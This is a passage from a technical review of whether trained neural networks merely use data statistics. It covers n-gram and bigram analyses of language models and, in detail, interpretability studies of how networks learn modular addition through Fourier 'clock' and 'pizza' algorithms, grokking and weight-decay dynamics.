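Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for two-token statistics inside trained models. They kept each model's weights fixed and searched for a small subset that would predict the next token from the current one alone. To test a subset, they set all the other weights to 0, except the embeddings and a few scaling weights. About 10 million weights were enough to come close to the best match, whatever the size of the model. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, the predictions of a subset with 0.17 per cent of the weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the two-token predictions,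 compared with 0.63 for the full model. Removing such a subset from a trained model severely damaged its predictions.

In this Pythia model, the subset matched the two-token frequencies best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model did. The subset was still there when training ended at step 143,000, though it needed more weights to match the frequencies equally well. So the model kept its two-token statistics and added other processes to them. The method can exaggerate what a network contains, since searching for a subset is itself a kind of training. Chang and Bergen even found subsets that made two-token predictions in untrained models, although the match was worse.

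Longer n-grams can describe many of a trained model's individual predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used rules that keep some of the preceding tokens, ignore others and allow any token in certain places. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule's most likely token matched the model's in 79 per cent of cases for a model trained on simple children's stories, and in 68 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

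Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's prediction, from 378 rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. If ten unrelated rules each had a one-in-five chance of agreeing with the model, at least one would agree 89 per cent of the time. Nguyen's rules overlap, so this calculation doesn't apply directly, but it shows why 79 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. Choosing the right rule for each context would be a large part of making the prediction.

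*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models? (2024)* notes that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but reports that they learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than methods that simply count.

### Is the order in the network or in the data?

Networks might learn low-order statistics first because of how gradient descent works, or because low-order patterns happen to be the strongest in photographs and text. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how models develop during training, suggests the second explanation. The real bias may be towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and these may tend to have simple statistics because of nature or the way people collect data.

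In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise from them, on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from photographs and from random images with the same means and covariances. After that, it became better on photographs. Learning means and covariances before higher-order statistics is therefore not limited to networks that classify images or predict words.

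Bardone and colleagues analysed a one-unit network on artificial data with two hidden directions, one that shows up in the covariances and another that shows up only in fourth-order statistics. A random starting direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with each of them, or 0.1 when d = 100. The gradient's pull towards a hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, where k is the order of the pattern. This gives 0.1 for the covariance pattern (k = 2) and 0.001 for the fourth-order one (k = 4). They proved that the network needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find the covariance direction, but at least on the order of d³ to find the fourth-order direction if the two patterns occur independently. For d = 100, these are a hundred and a million examples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

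In this model, the fourth-order pattern is present from the start and does not weaken as d grows, so the pattern's frequency alone can't explain the delay. Other algorithms might need only about d² examples, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from this way of training. The difficulty also depends on the data. If the two patterns tend to occur together, learning the first can lead the network to the second, and not many more than d examples are then enough, given a favourable random start. Bardone and colleagues also say that their theory for independent patterns does not explain how quickly the diffusion model began to use higher-order correlations in real photographs. The caution from Biderman and colleagues therefore remains reasonable for natural data.

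### When estimating a statistic is the task

The frequencies in these experiments came from the training data. A model can also compute a statistic from its current input, which is the right approach for some tasks. In 2024, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The transformers learned to count the transitions in their input.

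Suppose a chain has produced the sequence A B A A B A B A. The symbols that followed an A were B, A, B and B, so B followed A three times out of four. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is B is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. If each sequence comes from a different chain, the model can't have learned the answer in training. It has to find the earlier As and count the symbols that followed them.

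This procedure computes a statistic, and it is also a task algorithm because it works for any sequence. Describing the running model as "computing statistics" is therefore true and informative, but "just" would be misleading if it meant that the model carries out no procedure. Critics usually claim that networks weigh frequencies remembered from training, and this model doesn't fit that description.

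Ordinary language models seem to acquire a similar ability. Belrose and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model predicted later tokens in their artificial sequences better than earlier ones. For sequences based on token pairs, it did so only after training step 8,000. Both results suggest that the model was estimating frequencies from the sequence, although the researchers did not identify the mechanism.

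In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues reported that a transformer can carry out steps of gradient descent while it processes an input, without changing its own weights. Suppose the input lists two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6, and the transformer has to predict y for x = 4. The average of xy over the examples is 7.5. For the model y = wx, with half the average squared error as the loss, one gradient step from w = 0 with a step size of 0.4 gives w = 0.4 × 7.5 = 3, so the prediction is 12.

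A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can get the same result without storing w. It multiplies each example's x by the new x to measure their similarity, which gives 4 and 8. It then weights the two values of y by these numbers, adds them, and scales the total by half the step size: 0.2 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) = 12. This calculation is therefore a weighted sum of similarities, an estimate based on an average, and a step of gradient descent at the same time.

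Other researchers doubt that this result applies to large pretrained models. Training a transformer on lists of small regression problems strongly favors learning such a procedure, whereas language models are trained mostly on ordinary text.

### When every order counts as statistics

A critic can accept that trained networks go beyond word frequencies and covariances, but reply that they just use higher-order statistics. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) develop this idea in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, though not as a criticism of networks. They argue that image classifiers succeed by finding correlations among many pixels. For the MNIST digits, they compare the probability that two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white with the corresponding probability for three pixels. The three-pixel probabilities separate digits such as 4 and 7 much better.

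This is a substantial claim about images. As a general defence of "just statistics", however, it fails if there is no limit on the order, because any function of a finite set of inputs can be written as a sum of products. On the two-hour clock, for example, the sum of a and b is exactly a + b − 2ab. On the seven-hour clock, let a₅ be 1 if the first number is 5 and 0 otherwise, and define the other inputs in the same way. A true adder gives the answer 2 when the following sum equals 1:

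a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀ + a₃b₆ + a₄b₅ + a₅b₄ + a₆b₃

The lookup table that lacks 5 + 4 has a similar formula, but the term a₅b₄ belongs to the answer 0 instead of 2. The similarity rule can also be written this way. All three programs "use second-order combinations of the inputs", so that description doesn't distinguish them. With more inputs, the order may have to be higher, but describing the programs by their order still wouldn't distinguish them.

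The formula for the average loss contains moments of every order, and for inputs within a fixed range, all the moments together determine the whole distribution of the data. Saying that a network's loss depends on statistics of some order therefore means only that it depends on the data, which would be true whether the network added perfectly or looked up its answers in a table.

The fallback also extends the word "statistic" beyond numbers computed from actual data. If 5 + 4 is missing from the training text, then "5 + 4 =" occurs zero times, and the frequency with which 2 follows it is 0/0, which is undefined. A network that answers 2 cannot have looked up that frequency. It may have used averages over the other sums, and some of those averages can contain the structure of the clock, but this doesn't explain how the network gets from them to the answer.

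The critics' claim becomes testable again when they specify a limit on the statistics a network uses. The claim that a network uses only means and covariances fits ResNet18's accuracy for about 50 training steps and then fails. The claim that a language model uses only five-word frequencies and similarity of meaning closely fits some copies saved early in training, but leaves up to half of the variation in the largest trained models unexplained. Batterman and Woodward's version is also testable. They link networks' success to particular regularities in images, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness, which implies that networks should do worse on data without these regularities. They cite tables of mixed measurements as a case where networks do worse.

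## Modular addition: the algorithm found inside trained networks

Researchers have worked out a trained network's procedure in the most detail for addition on a clock. The networks they have analysed mostly turn the numbers into angles and add the angles. This is a task algorithm because it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

### Adding with angles

If the seven hours are spaced evenly around a circle, each is about 51.4 degrees from the next. Then 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The procedure needs no separate rule for subtracting 7, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

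A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the corresponding point on the circle. For a number a on a clock with p hours, these are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets the angle between neighbouring numbers. On the seven-hour clock, that angle is 51.4 degrees if k = 1 and 102.9 degrees if k = 2.

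Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates for the sum of two angles, A and B:

- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With k = 1, 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which are the values for 2.

Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others if p is prime. To calculate it, the network multiplies the sum's cosine by the cosine for c, multiplies the sum's sine by the sine for c, and adds the results. The cosine and sine for c never change, so they can be weights, and this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The scores for 5 + 4 are:

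| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but 1 and 3 come fairly close, each scoring 0.62. When all three frequencies are added, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

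### A network that adds on a 113-hour clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure in a small transformer. It had one attention layer, with four heads working in parallel, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers on a 113-hour clock and tested it on the rest. It soon fitted all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

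The network used surprisingly few frequencies. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies, just as any of the three programs for the seven-hour clock can be written as a sum of products, so finding waves in a network is not informative in itself. But this network's embedding table contained only six frequencies to any noticeable extent, and the later layers relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). These five accounted for almost all of the weights leading from the 512 units to the answers. In the units' combined output, Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each of the five frequencies. In each case, a single such term explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation.

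Using several frequencies helps because, on a large clock, a single frequency can give a wrong answer nearly the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 hours off scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, its total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

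The identities also require the network to multiply cosines and sines, which a weighted sum cannot do. Part of this happens in the attention layer. A head mixes information from the two numbers, with weights that add up to almost exactly 1. Suppose the weight on the first number is 0.5 + m(cos A − cos B), where m is a constant, and that the head mixes the values cos A and cos B. The result is

(cos A + cos B)/2 + m(cos A − cos B)²

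and expanding the square gives a term with cos A cos B. Nanda and colleagues measured attention weights close to this form in all four heads. Two of the heads produced such products, while the other two mainly strengthened the signal from the embedding.

The network does contain small lookup tables. The embedding is a table with a row for each of the 113 numbers, and the attention weights depend on other tables of the same length. But like the 200 digit sums in column addition, these tables have no entries for whole problems.

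To test whether the close fit was a coincidence, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. When they deleted the ten directions in the units' activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

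Replacing 433 of the 512 units with fitted formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy. Four more networks with different random starts each used three or four frequencies. The frequencies differed between networks, but deleting them had the same effect.

### Memorising, circuit formation and clean-up

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, they could measure how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved during training. They used two progress measures. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it is low once the circuit works. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. A memorised answer for a single pair is spread evenly over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects it, and the excluded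 loss stays low while the network relies on memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The sudden improvement on hidden pairs came in the clean-up phase, when the adder already existed and the memorised answers were disappearing. All five networks had finished memorising after about 1,400 epochs, but the later phases varied in length.

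In this network, the critics' description is right early in training and wrong later. At 1,400 epochs, the network answers from memory and fails on new pairs. The finished network does poorly even on its training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, so it has no stored table of answers to use instead. Every update used averages over the same 3,830 or so training pairs, so training on statistics produced first a table and then an algorithm for addition. This supports the modest reply to the critics, that gradient descent can build a task algorithm into the weights. The boldest reply remains unsupported, because none of these measurements shows that the updates correspond to steps of an addition.

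The clean-up depends on weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, each update shrinks every weight by about 0.1 per cent, so a weight would halve in roughly 700 updates if the gradient did nothing to maintain it. Remembering thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than adding, so once both solutions fit the training data, weight decay favours adding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that a 2023 account based on this competition between solutions correctly predicted that networks can also lose the ability to generalise, or "ungrok".

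Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show how much the result depends on the strength of the decay. They trained two-layer networks on 80 per cent of the pairs, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Hidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fits them | Fits the random labels | 0% correct |
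| 0.0001 | Fits them | Fits the random labels | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Fits them | Ignores the random labels | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

The second network apparently combines a general procedure with memorised exceptions, so "table" and "adder" can both partly describe one network. The third gives answers that contradict some of its training data. A lookup table can't do that, but a rule that averages over similar examples could.

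Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, saw a similar change with a measure that does not involve frequencies. They trained networks to add on a 31-hour clock and calculated how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 units of the first layer. When a network first fitted its training pairs, the weights were spread almost perfectly evenly. By the time its accuracy on hidden pairs reached 95 per cent, they were spread as if only about 60 per cent of the units were in use.

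The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues have a weakness that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as typical. Researchers derive them from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier copies of the network, so they must first know what the network ends up learning. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the highest excluded loss, which removes the need to know the five in advance but still assumes that the network will use waves. They also say that they can't predict when the sudden improvement will come.

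### The clock and the pizza

Small changes to a network can lead it to learn a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the Clock. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight and so cannot multiply them. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles, but the networks with constant attention used a different method, called the Pizza.

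The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint's angle, measured from the centre, is either the average of the two numbers' angles or exactly opposite it. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum of the two angles in both cases, because doubling turns the half-turn difference into a full turn. A network can roughly double an angle t without multiplying, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ordinary units can compute an absolute value.

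The resulting scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock with k = 1, this factor is 0.90, so the right answer scores 0.90 and the best wrong one 0.56. For 5 + 1, two numbers on almost opposite sides of the circle, the factor is 0.22, and the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. The Pizza therefore makes errors on particular pairs unless the network combines several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a constant-attention network with only one of its six circles, its accuracy fell from 100 to 32.8 per cent.

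The extra factor also distinguishes the methods. For a constant-attention network reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the switch occurred at stronger attention.

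Many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly, only 34 per cent had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Of those with two to four layers, 6 to 12 per cent did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how they add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of this task, including *The Clock and the Pizza*. The regularity may hold only for the networks researchers have chosen to analyse.

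### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different these procedures are. They trained Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and plain layered networks, with one to four layers. In nearly all cases, the units in the first layer responded to each number approximately as a single wave. Replacing those units with exact waves usually left the accuracy at 100 per cent.

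McCracken and colleagues describe the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On a 91-hour clock, only the number 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, so finding the two remainders is enough to find the number. A clock with a prime number of hours can't be split this way. But a unit tuned to one frequency is active for only some of the possible answers, and units tuned to other frequencies are active for different groups of answers. The right answer is the one these groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the clock's size is enough to separate the right answer from the others by a clear margin, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

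Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further. They argue from hundreds of circuits that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, using equivalent representations. The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. The extra factor that Zhong and colleagues measured is real, but it can be treated as an implementation detail. A description loose enough to cover every network would be as empty as "uses statistics of some order", but this one at least makes a falsifiable prediction about the number of frequencies. For the dispute about statistics, it matters more that the Clock and the Pizza both calculate the sum rather than look it up.

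He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how unreliable single units produce a reliable answer. In their two-layer networks, each unit has one frequency and its own phase φ, which is how far its wave is shifted. For some of their theory they use units that square their input. Such a unit computes (cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ))² and passes it to answer c with the weight cos(C + 2φ), where C is the angle for c. If the phases of many units are spread evenly, averaging over them cancels most terms and leaves

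½ cos(A + B − C) + ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2B − C)

The first term favours the right answer. The other two favour twice the first number and twice the second, which are usually wrong. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock, these are 3 and 1. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, 3 and 1 score 0.375 each, and the remaining answers score −0.5. The network's scores are therefore imperfect, but the right answer always gets the highest one.

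Other studies tested whether the method depends on how the network is trained or what form the numbers take. Sager and colleagues compared many training rules, including one that replaces the gradient of the loss with signals from a controller that steers the outputs towards the right answers. Networks trained with some rules only memorised, but every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, though the number of units involved varied widely. For two of the training methods, they fitted a formula made of waves to the networks' outputs. The formula alone classified every hidden pair correctly, even though the networks trained by one of these methods averaged only 97.6 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum.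 Its attention layer contained the separate cosines and sines, and the next layer contained their products.

In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) give the most detailed qualification, based on the original network. They confirmed that its public copy answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, then gave it inputs between and around the 113 points it was trained on. If the network combined angles exactly as the identities require, tiny circles of such inputs would stay circles. Instead they became ellipses, typically about twice as long as they were wide, and in some regions they were also flipped over. The network thus approximates the ideal multiplication but departs from it between the trained points, where the task has no inputs. The amount of distortion around a given pair was almost unrelated to how far the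 correct answer outscored the others.

### How far the result reaches

Modular addition is unusually favourable to the defenders because it has an exact rule and few possible inputs. Even a training set with 30 per cent of the pairs includes each number about 34 times in each position, so the hidden pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers. Text and photograph data are less complete and noisier, and there may be no exact rule for the whole task. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

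A further restriction is that the networks needed regularisation, a term for weight decay and similar pressures towards simpler solutions. Without it, they did not generalise within the training time. The memorising network already had almost no training error, so reducing prediction error was not enough by itself to replace the table. Nanda and colleagues also cite work suggesting that peculiarities of some training methods can have a similar effect without explicit weight decay, so generalisation may require some such pressure rather than weight decay in particular.

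The researchers also knew what to look for. Mathematicians have long used waves to describe clocks, and a network whose method has no familiar mathematical description might have looked like noise. This nearly happened with modular multiplication, where a 2024 study reported that trained networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gets further by first relabelling the numbers so that multiplication becomes addition, and then looking for waves. On the seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so these numbers get the labels 0 to 5 in that order. To multiply 5 by 4, one adds their labels, 5 and 4, on a six-hour clock. The result is 3, the label of 6, and 5 × 4 is indeed 6 on the seven-hour clock. A search for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers would miss this structure.

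Even for addition, the explanation is incomplete. A network with a single layer of units and no embedding table learns every available frequency, but adding a second layer or an embedding table reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this reduction but don't know why it happens.

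## Predicting the learned algorithm from the training data

Examining a trained network can show which procedure it uses, but not why gradient descent produced it. Explaining that requires working forwards from the training data and the initial weights. Wang and colleagues attempt this for the two-layer networks in their experiments with weight decay and random labels. They identify which averages over the training pairs drive the early updates, and argue that these averages lead the network to form waves. If they are right, someone with only the addition table could have predicted the waves before training.

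### The average behind the early updates

Each unit in these networks has three lists of weights, u for the first number, v for the second and w for the answer. Each list has one entry for every hour on the clock. When the network receives the numbers a and b, the unit adds u(a) and v(b) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by w(c) and adds the product to the score of c.

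Suppose all the weights start close to 0. The network then gives every answer almost the same probability, and the nonlinear function is roughly a multiple of the sum plus a multiple of its square. The square is

(u(a) + v(b))² = u(a)² + 2u(a)v(b) + v(b)²

and only the middle term depends on both numbers together. Neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so the main effects of the other terms cancel over the full addition table. What remains is the average of

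u(a) × v(b) × w(a + b)

over all pairs, where a + b is the sum on the clock. The early updates raise this average above the value it would have if the answers were unrelated to the numbers.

For a particular first number x, u(x) therefore changes in proportion to the average of v(y) × w(x + y) over all second numbers y, minus the average of v times the average of w. Weight decay also removes a small fraction of u(x) at each update. The data enter this formula as the probabilities that the second number is y and the answer is z, given that the first number is x. Wang and colleagues call these "probability signatures", following a 2025 paper by Yao and Xu on language models. For the complete addition table, these statistics contain all the information in the table.

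### Shift matrices and waves

A clock with three hours is small enough to write out. If the first number is 1, the probabilities are:

| Second number | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by 3 gives a shift matrix, which turns a list (p, q, r) into (q, r, p). Every entry moves one place to the left, and the first entry goes to the end. When the first number is 2, the matrix moves every entry two places, and when it is 0, the matrix leaves the list unchanged. The probabilities therefore show that adding 1 always moves the answer along by one hour.

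Three points on a circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, form a list that changes in a simple way when shifted. A shift by one place gives 120, 240 and 0 degrees, which is the original list with every angle increased by 120 degrees. A shift by two places increases every angle by 240 degrees. A list is an eigenvector of a matrix if the matrix only multiplies it by a number. If the points are written as complex numbers, turning them all by the same angle is such a multiplication, so this list is an eigenvector of all three shift matrices. Most lists are not. Shifting (1, 0, 0) by one place, for example, gives (0, 0, 1), which is not a multiple of the original.

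The horizontal coordinates of the three points (1, −0.5, −0.5) form a cosine wave, and the vertical ones (0, 0.87, −0.87) form a sine wave. On a larger clock, the shared eigenvectors are waves of every available frequency, the same waves that researchers found in trained networks. The constant list (1, 1, 1) is also a shared eigenvector, but subtracting the product of the averages removes it from the updates.

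A small calculation shows how the average builds a wave that fits the sum. Let v = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which is largest for the second number 0, and let w = (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1), which is largest for the answer 1. Both lists average 0, so there is nothing to subtract. The changes in u are proportional to the following averages:

- for u(0): (0.2 × −0.1 + −0.1 × 0.2 + −0.1 × −0.1)/3 = −0.01
- for u(1): (0.2 × 0.2 + −0.1 × −0.1 + −0.1 × −0.1)/3 = 0.02
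- for u(2): (0.2 × −0.1 + −0.1 × −0.1 + −0.1 × 0.2)/3 = −0.01

The update pushes u towards a wave that is largest when the first number is 1. The unit then responds most strongly when the first number is 1, the second is 0 and the answer is 1, which is a correct sum.

### Competition between frequencies

Larger clocks have several frequencies. On the seven-hour clock there are three, and a unit with random initial weights contains some of each. Because every shift matrix has the same waves as eigenvectors, the leading terms of the update do not mix the frequencies. Let U, V and W be the strengths of one frequency in a unit's three lists. If the peaks of the waves match, as in the example, the strengths change at the rates

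- U: C × V × W − λU
- V: C × U × W − λV
- W: C × U × V − λW

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. Each frequency has its own three equations, and no other frequency appears in them.

If all three strengths equal m, then m grows at the rate Cm² − λm. The hidden bits' weights in the parity network grew in the same accelerating way. With C = 1 and no weight decay, a frequency that starts slightly ahead soon dominates:

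| Time | Frequency starting at 0.10 | Frequency starting at 0.08 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.38 | 26 |

With weight decay, a frequency must start above a threshold to grow. If λ is 0.09, the frequency that starts at 0.10 still grows, because 0.10² is more than 0.09 × 0.10, while the one that starts at 0.08 shrinks. The equations hold only for small weights, so growth in a real network slows down well before it reaches the values in the last row.

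He and colleagues had described the same competition in February 2026 and analysed what happens when the peaks do not match. The growth of a frequency is then multiplied by the cosine of the mismatch. A mismatch of 60 degrees halves the growth, and one of more than 90 degrees makes the wave shrink at first. Meanwhile, the updates turn the waves towards a match, faster when the waves are larger. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its size and mismatch under the random initial weights. They prove that, for units that square their input, if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial mismatch very probably wins.

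Each unit therefore ends up with a frequency whatever its random start, and the start determines which one. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in networks with different starts. It does not explain why those networks used so few frequencies, because frequencies compete only within a unit. When He and colleagues trained 512 units on a 23-hour clock, all 11 frequencies appeared among them.

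He et al. start by writing the weights as waves because earlier work had found waves in trained networks. This is valid, since any list of weights can be written that way, but it doesn't explain how someone who had never seen a trained network would know to look for waves. Wang et al. derive the waves from the addition table by calculating which eigenvectors its matrices share. Mathematicians have long known that shift matrices have waves as eigenvectors, and the derivation shows that these matrices appear in the gradient.

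### How well the equations match real training

The most direct test used the full table of the seven-hour clock. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 units by ordinary gradient descent, and also simulated the simplified equations from the same initial weights. About half the units settled on a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93 per cent of them. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right about a third of the time. The test does not measure generalisation, because the network trained on every pair. It also leaves the other half of the units unexplained.

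The derivation also implies that the square in the unit's nonlinear function is essential. Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this, because networks did badly with functions that have no squared part near 0. Those with a purely linear function could hardly fit the training pairs, and those with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, generalised very poorly. Networks whose units squared their input generalised well with suitable weight decay. So did networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, although the derivation does not strictly cover ReLU because it has a corner at 0.

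He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without adjusting any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the square, the fourth power and the absolute value, but fell to about 4 per cent, or chance level, when the units returned their input unchanged or cubed it. The weights had therefore come to depend on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which includes the squared part.

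Wang and colleagues also trained larger networks, with 2,000 units, on 80 per cent of the pairs from a 113-hour clock, and gave a tenth of those training pairs random labels. The matrices are then no longer exact shifts. If 5 + 4 is absent from the training data for the seven-hour clock, for instance, the matrix for the first number 5 has one entry missing. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average over random choices of training data, the leading term keeps its direction and the random labels shrink it by 10 per cent. The missing and wrong entries add an error that averages 0. A wave can therefore grow from averages over the available sums and give an answer for 5 + 4 too, even though the frequency of that answer is undefined because the pair never appears in the data.

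In these experiments, the direction of the simplified gradient agreed well with that of the real one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means identical directions). The agreement should get worse with less data. For a network of this kind trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, even without random labels, the paper's formula gives a bound on the variance of the error that is about six times as large.

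### What weight decay removes

The growth threshold also helps explain why outcomes differed with and without weight decay. In the networks that generalised, weight decay shrank most units towards 0, while a few grew, with nearly all their strength in a single frequency. Wang and colleagues separated the contributions of correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs and found that the correctly labelled ones drove almost all of this growth. At the strongest weight decay setting, no unit passed the threshold, and all the weights shrank to 0.

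The threshold alone does not explain why the network without weight decay only memorised, because the strongest frequency still dominates in the equations when λ = 0. The network's memorised answers must come from terms that the approximation leaves out, such as the errors due to missing pairs and random labels. The experiments also mostly used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the update of each weight, so their decay settings are not directly comparable with λ in the equations.

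He and colleagues followed memorisation more closely in a network trained on three quarters of the pairs from a 23-hour clock. The network treats a + b and b + a as the same input. As it memorised, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to about 70 per cent, because most of them were training pairs in reverse order. It got the rest wrong. By then most units already had a dominant frequency mixed with weaker ones, which weight decay later removed. This network therefore memorised with the same weights that were becoming the adder, and its early waves contained distortions that fitted the particular training pairs.

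### Why random labels are easier at first

During the first 100 passes through the data, the loss fell faster on randomly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones at almost every proportion of random labels that Wang and colleagues tried. This looks odd if the gradient contains the structure of addition from the start.

They explain it by counting pairs that share both a number and a label. On the seven-hour clock, correct sums that begin with 5 all have different answers, and so do correct sums that end with 4. But if 5 + 4 has a random label, each of the 12 other pairs in the full table that begin with 5 or end with 4 has the same label with probability 1/7. On average, about 1.7 of them share it. If a tenth of all labels are random, a correct sum shares its label with only about 0.17 such pairs on average.

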